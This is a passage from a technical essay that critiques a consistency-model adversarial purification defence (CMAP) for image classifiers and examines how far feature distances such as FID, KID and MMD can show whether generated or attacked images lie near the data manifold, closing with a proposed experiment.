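The attack was strong, since it could change an image by an L2 distance of up to 2, while a bound of 8/255 on every pixel of an MNIST digit allows only 0.88. Weaker perturbations may be harder for a diffusion model to learn. But the experiment shows that the distance between generated and adversarial images in Zhang and colleagues' histograms is not inherent to generative models. A model reproduces the fine detail of its training images, which in their case were clean.

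### A defence that searches the latent space

Zhang and colleagues call their defence Consistency Model-based Adversarial Purification, or CMAP. Given a possibly attacked image x̂, it starts from K random latent vectors z₁, …, z_K and adjusts them to minimise

1/K · Σ [ ‖g(zᵢ) − x̂‖₁ − α · SSIM(g(zᵢ), x̂) ] + β · [ ‖m‖² + ‖s − 80‖² ].

The first part makes the generated images g(zᵢ) resemble the input. It adds up the absolute differences between pixel values and subtracts a multiple of the structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images. The second part, the latent constraint, takes the mean m and standard deviation s of each latent number over the K vectors and pulls them towards 0 and 80, their values in the distribution that the consistency model starts from.

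For CIFAR-10, CMAP uses ten latent vectors and 200 steps. The classifier labels the ten resulting images, and the most common label becomes the prediction. Under PGD, this vote is about five percentage points more accurate than picking one of the ten at random.

The table compares CMAP with DiffPure and two other diffusion purifiers. GNSP purifies in several rounds with increasing noise, and FreqPure works with an image's spatial frequencies. The PGD attack averages over the defence's randomness.

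| Purifier | No attack | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.27% | 48.27% | 13.33% | 64.93% | 21.40% |
| GNSP | 90.40% | 55.87% | 21.10% | 70.40% | 33.80% |
| FreqPure | 93.96% | 45.00% | 9.17% | 70.84% | 27.29% |
| CMAP | 88.73% | 74.60% | 64.53% | 78.67% | 80.73% |

Under PGD at the usual bound, CMAP was 18.73 points better than the best earlier purifier. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, its lead was 6.47 points with a ResNet-50 classifier (39.87% against 33.40%). But GNSP did better than CMAP on CIFAR-10 (88.53% against 83.53%) under an attack that treats the purifier as if it left images unchanged.

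### What happens without the constraint

Zhang and colleagues found that, with β set to zero, accuracy under PGD rose to a peak and then fell markedly as the search for a matching image from the consistency model went on. They explain that the latent vectors begin to fit the perturbation, and that the output can end up identical to the attacked image. If the model could produce only natural images, a longer search would not lower accuracy, because it would settle on the natural image most like the input.

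The generator must therefore be able to produce images close enough to attacked photographs to fool the classifier. The mean and standard deviation of the latent vectors also drifted far from their normal values during these searches. This supports a weaker version of Zhang and colleagues' claim, namely that perturbed images come from unusual latent vectors.

The constraint involves a compromise:

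| Weight of the constraint (β) | No attack | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.53% | 65.07% |
| 0.0005 | 88.73% | 74.60% |
| 0.002 | 80.67% | 71.20% |

A weak constraint lets the search copy the input closely, including the perturbation. A strong one prevents it from copying even the natural content.

The constraint may also work for a reason unrelated to the data manifold. If each image had only one latent vector, ten vectors that all reproduced the attacked image would be identical, and their standard deviation would be 0 instead of 80. Forcing the vectors apart would then prevent them from all fitting the same image exactly, whether or not that image is natural.

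Zhang and colleagues tried other generators in place of the consistency model. With a GAN, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images dropped to 45.80%, and under PGD it was 40.80%. They attacked only the classifier in this test, because attacks through the GAN succeeded less than 5% of the time. The GAN version lost little accuracy to the attack but usually failed to find an image with the right content. Zhang and colleagues blame the shape of the latent space, which makes the search unstable. They note that the GAN can generate high-quality samples, so good random samples are not enough for this kind of purification.

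A VAE gave the opposite result on CIFAR-10, with 92.80% accuracy on clean images but only 58.80% under a PGD attack, presumably because it could copy more of the perturbation along with the content. But on ImageNet-100, the VAE beat the consistency model both under attack (43.60%) and on clean images (68.20%). The advantage does not seem to depend on the particular latent space sampled for the histograms.

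### The theorem behind the constraint

To justify the constraint, Zhang and colleagues present a theorem on how an attack shifts an image's latent vector. They assume that natural images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and the same standard deviation σₓ in every direction. The theorem is wrong, but a corrected version supports the constraint better than the original.

Along the deterministic path that connects an image to its latent vector, the image changes with the noise level t according to

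dx/dt = −t · ∇ log p_t(x).

With Gaussian data, p_t is also Gaussian, with variance σₓ² + t², so its score is −(x − μ)/(σₓ² + t²). Substituting this gives

dx/dt = t · (x − μ) / (σₓ² + t²).

The solution at the final noise level T is

x_T − μ = (x₀ − μ) · √(σₓ² + T²) / σₓ.

The flow only stretches space around the mean, so an attack that moves an image by ε moves its latent vector by ε · √(σₓ² + T²)/σₓ. The standard deviation of the latent vectors is √(σₓ² + T²), so this shift is ε/σₓ standard deviations, the same as for the images.

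With σₓ = 0.25 and T = 80, the flow stretches a change of 8/255, or 0.031, in one pixel value by a factor of 320, to about 10. The latent values have a standard deviation of 80, so the shift is 0.125 standard deviations, the same as before the flow.

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues instead makes the difference between the two latent vectors a random Gaussian term plus c · ε, where

c = E[t / (σₓ² + t²)] − 1.

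When ε is zero, the two images are identical and must have the same latent vector because the path is deterministic, but the random term in the theorem remains. The proof treats the score as fresh random noise at every step, although the image's position on the path determines the score. The proof also reverses the sign of the flow, so points move towards the mean when they should move outwards.

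A remark after the proof contains a separate slip. With t averaged evenly from 0 to 1,

c = ½ · ln(1 + 1/σₓ²) − 1,

which is zero when 1 + 1/σₓ² = e². The variance is then 1/(e² − 1), or about 0.157. Zhang and colleagues give 1/99, the answer one gets by reading the natural logarithm as a logarithm to base 10. They argue that real data rarely have such a small variance, so the shift will hardly ever vanish. But a variance of 0.157 means a standard deviation of 0.40, which is unremarkable for pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. By their own formula, the shift could be close to zero for ordinary images.

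In the correct formula the shift is never zero. It becomes informative when the data vary more in some directions than in others, because each direction is then stretched by a different amount. Suppose images vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 along the manifold and 1/255 away from it. A change of 8/255 along the manifold moves the latent vector by 0.125 standard deviations, which is too little to notice. The same change in an off-manifold direction moves it by 8 standard deviations. A perturbation that moved an image this far in most off-manifold directions would give it a highly abnormal latent vector, and a penalty on abnormal vectors would discourage reproducing the image.

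The calculation also shows the limits of the penalty. The stretching is reversible, so every image in pixel space has a latent vector, and this idealised generator can produce every adversarial example. Attacks along the manifold have ordinary latent vectors, so no penalty of this kind can exclude them. A trained consistency model only approximates the exact flow, and CMAP checks only means and standard deviations over ten vectors.

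### How strong were the attacks on CMAP?

An attacker with a bound of 16/255 can make every change that a bound of 8/255 allows, so doubling the bound cannot raise accuracy under the best possible attack. Yet CMAP's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 78.67% to 80.73%. The rise is about the size of the variation between runs, but accuracy should have clearly fallen, since the other three purifiers each lost more than half of theirs. AutoAttack also lowered CMAP's accuracy less than PGD did, although it is normally the stronger attack. It must have missed many attacks that would have succeeded.

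One likely reason is that the attacks did not follow CMAP's own search. Attacking a purifier properly requires knowing how a change to the input changes the final output, which for CMAP means tracing the effect through 200 steps of optimisation. Zhang and colleagues instead used a gradient from an ordinary denoising process that starts partway through the diffusion. They remark that gradient attacks have difficulty with CMAP because the perturbation cannot directly influence the latent vectors. But the input appears in the quantity that every step minimises, so the perturbation does influence them, although the influence is harder to compute.

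They also had to choose where the substitute process starts. PGD defeated the defended CIFAR-10 classifier for 23.8% of images at their setting of 0.3 and for 28.0% at 0.4. They preferred 0.3 because its attacks also fooled the undefended classifier 94.4% of the time, against 28.8% at 0.4. This is a reasonable way to compare settings, but it doesn't find the defence's lowest accuracy.

Because standard attacks might not suit their method, CMAP, Zhang and colleagues designed one for it. This "consistency-disruption attack" searches the latent space for images that resemble the clean original but fool the classifier, then pulls each image back within the perturbation bound. It tries several images per photograph and succeeds if any of them still fools the classifier after purification. Under this attack, CMAP's accuracy fell to 68% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on ImageNet-100.

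This result is their evidence that adversarial images are difficult to craft in the latent space. The attack is a useful addition, but it could be stronger. It searches for images that fool the classifier directly and relies on them also surviving purification, so it still does not trace the effect of the input through the defence. Its objective also keeps the penalty on unusual latent vectors, which a real attacker can ignore because they submit an image rather than a latent vector.

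Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) examined this problem in *TARO* for purifiers that optimise an image at test time, and found that attacks which do not differentiate correctly through the optimisation can greatly overstate a defence's accuracy. An attack that leaves out the purifier's inner optimisation loop may be testing an easier defence than the real one. The figures of 74.60% and even 68% are therefore upper limits on CMAP's accuracy under the best attack, possibly loose ones. CMAP would not necessarily collapse under a better attack, and Wesego and Rooshenas favour optimisation over standard diffusion purification and propose a new optimisation-based purifier.

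### Re-evaluations of diffusion purification

DiffPure's original evaluation reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255, using approximate gradients because exact ones needed too much memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, saved the image at each denoising step and recomputed the rest when needed, so that exact gradients fit in memory. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 45.69%, and a similar purifier with a different diffusion model scored 40.20%.

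Zhang and colleagues' own figure for DiffPure under PGD, 48.27%, is close to the result with exact gradients, so their substitute gradient seems adequate for DiffPure, which is itself a denoising process. This doesn't show that the substitute is adequate for CMAP, whose search works quite differently. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a limited attack on a purifier with only nine diffusion steps. The purifier's worst-case accuracy was 14.1%.

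Randomness accounts for much of the remaining accuracy. A diffusion purifier adds fresh noise each time it runs, so an attacker prepares the image against one set of random numbers and the defender uses another. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) used the same random numbers for the attack and the test. Accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a different attack, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%.

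The 23.7% figure estimates how much protection remains when the defender's randomness gives none, and so how much the purifier's geometry could be contributing. It does not predict how well the defence would work in use, because a real attacker would not normally know the defender's random numbers.

### Do purified images return to the originals?

Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moves attacked images farther from their clean originals, contrary to the usual view that it moves them back. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the original rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards, and structural similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The same happened with other attacks, with ImageNet and with harmless random noise.

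They found that purification brings neighbouring images together. With the random numbers fixed, it shrank a cloud of slightly different versions of one image from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. The cloud gathered around the purified version of the clean image rather than the clean image. An attacked image and its original therefore end up close to each other, some distance from where either started, and the classifier usually gives them the same label. Purifiers that shrank the cloud more were more accurate under attack with fixed randomness.

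Yuezhang and Wei explain the shrinking with Gaussian data. If a point moves a small step h along the score, a perturbation in a direction where the data have standard deviation σ is multiplied by

1 − h/σ².

If σ is again 0.25 along the manifold and 1/255 away from it, a step that halves an off-manifold perturbation shrinks one along the manifold by only about 0.01%. In real diffusion models, Yuezhang and Wei likewise found that perturbations shrank strongly at first and much less later, as the remaining perturbation came to lie along the manifold.

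This is decent evidence that the manifold picture partly explains why purification works. Most of an adversarial perturbation points off the manifold, and diffusion models suppress that part. The picture also predicts that attacks along the manifold should survive. Wesego and Rooshenas cite DiffBreak, a 2025 attack whose smooth, low-frequency changes can defeat standard diffusion purification. Photographs vary a lot in such smooth ways, so the score does little to remove the changes.

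*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reaches a similar view by mapping how purifiers respond to small changes in an image. Purification seldom restored the original response, and more often smoothed or redirected the perturbation.

The same seems to be true of CMAP. Zhang and colleagues measured the mean squared error between purified CIFAR-10 images and the clean originals:

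| Purifier | Mean squared error | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FreqPure | 0.0017 | 45.00% |
| DiffPure | 0.0047 | 48.27% |
| GNSP | 0.0076 | 55.87% |
| CMAP | 0.0101 | 74.60% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, CMAP's images are a distance of about 5.6 from the originals, more than three times the largest distance the attack allows. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CMAP also removes noise in the original photographs. But that distance amounts to about 26 brightness levels per pixel value, far more than sensor noise would normally explain.

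On CIFAR-10, the classifier was most accurate under attack with the purifiers that changed the images most. The pattern is weaker on ImageNet-100, and four purifiers are too few to establish a rule. CMAP's images kept more of the originals' structure than DiffPure's did, so the changes were not indiscriminate. Still, an image 5.6 away from the original could be a different natural image of the same frog or a smoothed picture that no camera would record, and the classifier's label does not distinguish the two.

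## How much can a distance between features prove?

A large distance between two sets of images shows that they differ in the features used to compute it. A small distance is harder to interpret, because the images may differ in ways those features do not capture. Neither result directly measures how far an image is from the data manifold. Agreement between several unrelated feature sets is much better evidence than a result from one, provided each can detect the kind of flaw in question.

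### Changes that a feature misses

Suppose a feature of a CIFAR-10 image x is a weighted sum of its 3,072 pixel values, f(x) = w · x. The weights are all the same size, some positive and some negative, and w has a length of 1, so each weight is either 1/√3,072 or −1/√3,072 (about 0.018 in size). There are many ways to alter every pixel value by exactly 4/255, and they affect f very differently:

- An attacker who wants f to rise raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one. All 3,072 contributions add up, and f rises by √3,072 × 4/255, or 0.87.
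- Random noise raises or lowers each value by the toss of a coin. The contributions mostly cancel, and f typically changes by 4/255, or about 0.016.
- A generator's flaw happens to follow the attacker's rule for half of the values and the opposite rule for the other half. The contributions cancel exactly, and f does not change. Geometrically, the flaw is at right angles to w.

All three changes have the same length in pixel space, 0.87. But suppose f has a standard deviation of 0.2 across clean images, and someone compares each changed set with the clean images using a Gaussian kernel on f with a bandwidth of 0.2. The squared MMD would be about 1.1 for the attacked images, 0.000002 for the noisy ones and zero for the flawed ones.

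The problem remains in a real classifier, which has many features. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 features, and they respond almost linearly to very small changes in the image. An image with 3,072 pixel values therefore has at least 3,072 − 512 = 2,560 independent directions in which a very small change leaves all 512 features nearly unchanged.

The classifier computes its label from the last hidden layer, so an attack must change that layer's features to change the label. Adversarial examples are therefore far from clean images in the attacked classifier's features partly by construction, whereas a generator's errors may be in any direction, including those that leave the features unchanged. Using features from a different network, as Gao and colleagues did in one experiment, reduces this bias but may not remove it, because attacks often transfer between networks.

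### Fréchet and kernel Inception distance

People who build image generators have long used feature distances to evaluate them, and much of the evidence about the limits of these distances comes from their work. The usual features are 2,048 numbers from a late layer of Inception-V3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs.

The *Fréchet Inception distance* (FID) summarises each set of images by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features. For real images r and generated images g,

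FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature this is simply (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A lower FID is better.

FID compares only the mean and covariance of two sets of features. If half the values in a set are −1 and half are +1, its distance from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is zero. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) moved four clusters of points steadily apart while holding the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance from the starting distribution stayed at zero, while MMD kept rising.

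The *kernel Inception distance* (KID), which *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) introduced, is the squared MMD between Inception features x and y with the kernel

k(x, y) = (x · y / d + 1)³,

where d is the number of features. Expanding the cube shows that KID compares the averages of products of up to three features, so it is zero whenever those averages match. Unlike FID, it has an unbiased estimator, so small samples do not systematically inflate it.

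### Different features, different rankings

The choice of features can even determine whether generated or adversarial images are farther from clean ones. With a Gaussian kernel on pixels, the squared MMD between clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images may be only about 0.00001. If a generator's images were perfect except for being 5 brightness levels too bright, their squared MMD from clean images would be roughly 0.001, a hundred times as large. A slightly brighter photograph is still a natural image, so this measure would rank images on the manifold as farther from clean images than adversarial images are.

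Inception features have a different weakness, which *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) traces to the network's training. Inception-V3 learned to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its features are one simple step away from the class scores. ImageNet has no class for people, so when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of a generated portrait affected FID most, those parts were often outside the face, where the network detected a seat belt or a bow tie.

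They then lowered FID without changing the generator. They generated 250,000 images, weighted them to minimise FID and drew 50,000 images according to the weights. The table shows how much the Fréchet distance fell for four kinds of feature.

| Images | Inception-V3 | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 66.4% | 37.0% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Cats | 63.0% | 41.8% | 9.4% | 10.7% |
| Cars | 62.7% | 33.1% | 10.0% | 5.4% |
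| Places | 72.3% | 38.5% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| Dogs | 42.2% | 17.1% | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The selected images did not look clearly better, and images with high and low weights had visible flaws about equally often. Much of the false improvement also appeared when the distance was computed with features from ResNet-50, which learned the same ImageNet classes as Inception-V3. Far less of it appeared with features from SwAV, which learned without class labels, or from CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. The selection also lowered KID as effectively as FID, so replacing the Fréchet distance with an MMD did not help while the features stayed the same.

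*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison of features with human judgement. They generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models and asked more than 1,000 paid participants whether individual images were real or generated. On three of the four datasets, people mistook diffusion images for real ones more often than they did GAN images. On the fourth, which contains faces, the rates were about equal. With Inception features, however, GANs often had a better FID than diffusion models.

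Replacing Inception with DINOv2 largely removed this disagreement. Stein and colleagues also found that Fréchet and kernel distances ranked the models almost identically when computed from the same features, so the choice of features mattered much more than the choice between the two distances. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) likewise finds that both Fréchet distance and MMD depend strongly on the features, and that neither matches human judgement better in every case.

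Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which combines CLIP features with a Gaussian kernel. To test it, they compared the text-to-image model Muse with a version that they stopped early to make its images worse. Human raters compared images for 1,633 prompts.

| | Full model | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |
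| Share of comparisons won with raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |

FID and KID both favoured the worse images. CMMD differs from them in both features and kernel, so this result alone does not show which change helped. *Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator* (2026) isolates the effect of the features in a comparison of CIFAR-10 images by keeping the Fréchet distance and replacing only Inception with DINOv2. It treats an MMD result, where both features and kernel change, as supporting evidence.

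Matching human judgement is a sensible goal when comparing how realistic different generators' images are, but less useful for deciding whether adversarial examples are farther from the manifold than generated images. People cannot see a perturbation of 4/255, so they would take attacked photographs for real ones. Features that matched human judgement perfectly would therefore place attacked photographs right next to clean images, closer than most generated images are.

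### What a large or small distance leaves open

Two sets of natural images can be far apart because they show different things. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) splits FID into contributions from separate directions in feature space. Between images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24.0% of the distance. It ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject, and the generated images were simpler than the photographs.

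Increasing the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50 improved the images according to a model of human preferences, but it also raised FID. Two-thirds of the increase came from the same direction. A photograph of one cup on a table is as natural as a photograph of a crowded kitchen, so that part of the increase isn't evidence that the images moved off the data manifold.

A small distance can mislead too. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FID between ImageNet's validation and training photographs is 1.68. Several recent generators score around 1.5 or lower, and Yang and colleagues reached 0.72 by training a generator directly to minimize the Fréchet distance. By this measure, generated images are closer to the training photographs than the validation photographs are, yet people can still tell generated images from real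 ones.

Yang and colleagues divide the Fréchet distance of generated images by that of validation photographs and average this ratio over six kinds of feature. The validation photographs score 1 by definition. Existing generators scored far higher, and training directly on Fréchet distances lowered the score to 1.89. The problem of generating ImageNet images looks nearly solved when measured by FID, but not when measured by this average.

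### Fréchet distance as a stand-in for the manifold

Some work on adversarial examples nevertheless uses a feature distance in place of distance to the manifold. In *Hard-label Manifolds*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied attackers who see only a classifier's output label and must find a perturbation by trial and error. Some of the attacks searched for a low-resolution perturbation and enlarged it to the size of the image. Others searched an autoencoder's latent space.

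To estimate how far the attacked images were from the manifold, Garcia and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance between 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and the attacked versions of them. They used a 64-feature layer of Inception-V3 because 100 images are far too few to estimate the covariance of the usual 2,048 features. The modified attacks had lower distances than the original attacks, in one case by a factor of about 100. They concluded that the modified attacks stay closer to the manifold.

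The conclusion may well be right, since coarse perturbations are smooth and photographs vary a lot in smooth ways. But the measurement mainly shows how much an attack changed the distribution of certain features. The attacked images are compared with their own originals, so an attack that does nothing scores exactly zero. A different set of 100 clean photographs would be just as natural as the originals, but it would score above zero by chance and might even score worse than some of the attacks.

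The choice of layer is another weakness. Garcia and colleagues describe Inception distances as reflecting high-level content, but the 64-number layer is close to the network's input and mostly captures simple local patterns. One advantage of the measure is that none of the attacks targeted Inception-V3, so the distances are not large by construction.

### From a set to a single image

A distance between distributions does not show where any one image lies. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, which is lower (closer to the ImageNet photographs) than the 58.6 scored by 512 held-out real photographs. The real photographs' score is high mainly because the sample is small.

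In this case the problem was the distance, not the features. Chen's own measure combines several statistics, including some that capture the spread of each set. Using the same Inception features, it scored the noise at 17.2 and the real photographs at 0.86. A permutation test found a clear difference from ImageNet for the noise but not for the real photographs.

Even a better distance between distributions could miss an attack. Suppose a classifier labels an image "dog" if the feature f from the first example is positive and "cat" if it is negative. Half of the images are cats with values around −0.435, and the other half are dogs with values around +0.435. An attack of 4/255 can raise f by 0.87 for every cat and lower it by 0.87 for every dog. If the two groups have the same spread, they swap places, so the attack changes almost every label but leaves the distribution of f the same. Every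 distance between the original and attacked distributions of f is therefore zero.

Measuring one image at a time doesn't solve the problem. Hwang, Lee and Lee, in *Anomaly Score*, describe two photographs some distance apart in feature space. One can add noise to the first until the noisy version is as far from it as the second photograph is, even though the noisy version is not a natural image.

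An attacker who knows which distance a defender computes can design the attack to keep that distance small, so results for standard attacks may not hold for attacks designed this way.

### When agreement between features counts

Feature distances still provide some evidence despite these problems. A flaw invisible in one set of features will often be visible in another, so each additional set that shows no difference makes a large hidden flaw less likely.

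Using several sets of features makes it less likely that a flaw goes unnoticed, but how much less depends on whether the sets tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose each of four sets has a 30% chance of missing a certain flaw. If the chances are independent, all four miss it only 0.8% of the time. If the four always miss it together, they do so 30% of the time, and the last three sets add nothing. In Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' experiment, ResNet-50 was a poor check on Inception-V3 because both networks had learned the same classes, while CLIP was a much better one.

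Several versions of one network therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence. *GPIC* (2026) compares eight versions of DINOv2 and finds that they rank five generators in broadly the same order, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.795 (1 is perfect agreement). This agreement is reassuring about DINOv2 distances, but all eight versions could share a weakness.

The features should also be unrelated to the generator. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) evaluates a generator that works in a space built on DINOv2 features, so it treats a CLIP-based MMD as the more independent measure. The same concern applies when one diffusion model's score is used to judge another's images. *AdvFD* (2026) describes a stronger form of the problem, "Fréchet hacking", in which a generator trained to reduce Fréchet distances in fixed features can improve quickly in those features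 and much more slowly in others.

When unrelated features do give the same result, it deserves some weight. Lee and Kim repeated their analysis with DINOv2 and again found that the largest contribution came from the generated images being too simple, so the finding is unlikely to be a quirk of Inception-V3.

Hwang and colleagues also found consistent results across networks, but these were less favourable to generated images. They altered each image slightly to move its features as far as possible, then measured the distance. On CIFAR-10, the features of generated images moved farther than those of photographs by 1.7%, 4.6% and 3.1% in three networks, including DINOv2. With 10,000 generated images, all three differences were statistically significant. On ImageNet, with a different generator, the differences ranged from 35% to 59%. These results suggest that the generated images do not match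 photographs exactly, though the CIFAR-10 differences are small.

### A test of the claim

A better test of whether generated images are closer than adversarial images to clean ones would use unrelated features and add the controls missing from the 2024 study. CIFAR-10 is a practical choice because its 10,000 test photographs are normally not used to train the generator or the classifier. Half would form the reference set, and the other half would supply the photographs to be altered. Each group in the table would contain 5,000 images.

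| Group | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | How large a distance arises by chance |
| Photographs attacked with PGD at 4/255 | Whether adversarial images are far from clean ones |
| Photographs with every value changed by 4/255, up or down at random | Whether any small change has the same effect |
| Photographs with a fixed, smooth pattern added | Whether the features detect flaws unlike an attack |
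| Generated samples | Whether they are close to clean images |
| Samples from a partly trained copy of the generator | Whether the features detect a worse generator |
| Generated samples attacked with PGD | Whether the distance depends on the attack or the source |

The team needs at least two generators: a consistency model, because Zhang and colleagues' defence uses one, and a GAN, because it isn't a diffusion model. All groups should have the same image size, file format and mix of classes. The team should also remove generated images that nearly duplicate training photographs, since Stein and colleagues found that most CIFAR-10 generators reproduce some of them. Such copies would be close to the manifold even if the generator hadn't learned its shape.

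Five kinds of feature would provide reasonably independent views:

- EPS, computed with a diffusion model trained on a different dataset;
- DINOv2 features;
- CLIP features;
- features from an untrained network, one of the alternatives that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suggest;
- simple statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels.

The comparison would leave out the attacked classifier's own features. For each kind of feature, it should use the same Gaussian kernel for every group, with a bandwidth equal to the median distance between reference photographs. A second bandwidth, about a sixth as wide, would help detect finer differences (Chen uses a similar pair). No kernel should be tuned on attacks or generated images. A separate comparison of how widely each group is spread would also be useful, since KID often missed differences in spread in one of Chen's experiments. With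 100 features and 100 images per set, when the spread was reduced by 5% to 25%, KID detected the change less than a quarter of the time.

The main result for each kind of feature would be

R = MMD²(generated, reference) / MMD²(attacked, reference).

R is close to 0 if generated images are much closer to photographs than attacked images are, and above 1 if they are farther. Yang and colleagues divide by the distance between two sets of photographs instead. That works for the Fréchet distance, which is above zero for any two finite samples, but not for the unbiased estimate of MMD², which averages zero between two sets of photographs. R is also meaningless for features in which attacked images cannot be distinguished from clean ones, because the claim that adversarial examples are far away fails for those features.

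Groups of 5,000 are large enough to be informative. When two sets have the same distribution, chance variation in the squared MMD is inversely proportional to the number of images, so it would be about a tenth of what it is with 500. The share of images that could be abnormal even though the sample looks normal would also fall, from about 0.6% to 0.06%. FID would be a poor choice here because Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 images for a reliable estimate. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) finds that FID clearly separates generated from real ImageNet images only with more than about 2,000 samples.

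Adding the smooth pattern at several lengths would show how sensitive each kind of feature is. The team would start at the length of the attack, 0.87, then try a half, a quarter and an eighth of that. If the pattern was detectable with DINOv2 features down to a length of 0.22, but no difference between generated images and photographs was, any flaw of that kind in the generated images would probably be shorter than 0.22. Flaws of other kinds could be larger, so testing several patterns would be better than testing one.

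The thresholds are a matter of judgement, so the team should fix them before computing any distances. A reasonable standard would be that the upper end of R's uncertainty range is below 0.25 for at least four of the five kinds of feature, and that those same features detect the quarter-strength pattern and the partly trained generator. Meeting this standard would be strong evidence that generated samples are much closer to clean images than attacked photographs are, and moderate evidence that the samples lie near the data manifold.

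Other outcomes would count against the claim or change its meaning:

- If R were above 1 for several kinds of feature that passed the sensitivity checks, generated images would be farther from clean images than adversarial ones by those measures.
- If R were low only for EPS, the overlap in the 2024 histograms would probably reflect the use of diffusion scores.
- If R were low only for features that missed the smooth pattern or the partly trained generator, the test would provide almost no evidence either way.
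- If random changes moved photographs as far as PGD did, the distance would reflect small alterations in general.
- If attacked generated images were as far away as attacked photographs, the source of an image would not matter.

All of this still relies on features as a substitute for the manifold. The team could check this substitute on a dataset whose manifold is known, such as the program-drawn letters of Stutz and colleagues. They could train a generator on the letters, then measure the actual distance of each generated and attacked image from the manifold. If the generated letters were farther from the manifold than the attacked ones, but EPS ranked them as closer, the EPS ranking for photographs would lose most of its value as evidence about the manifold.
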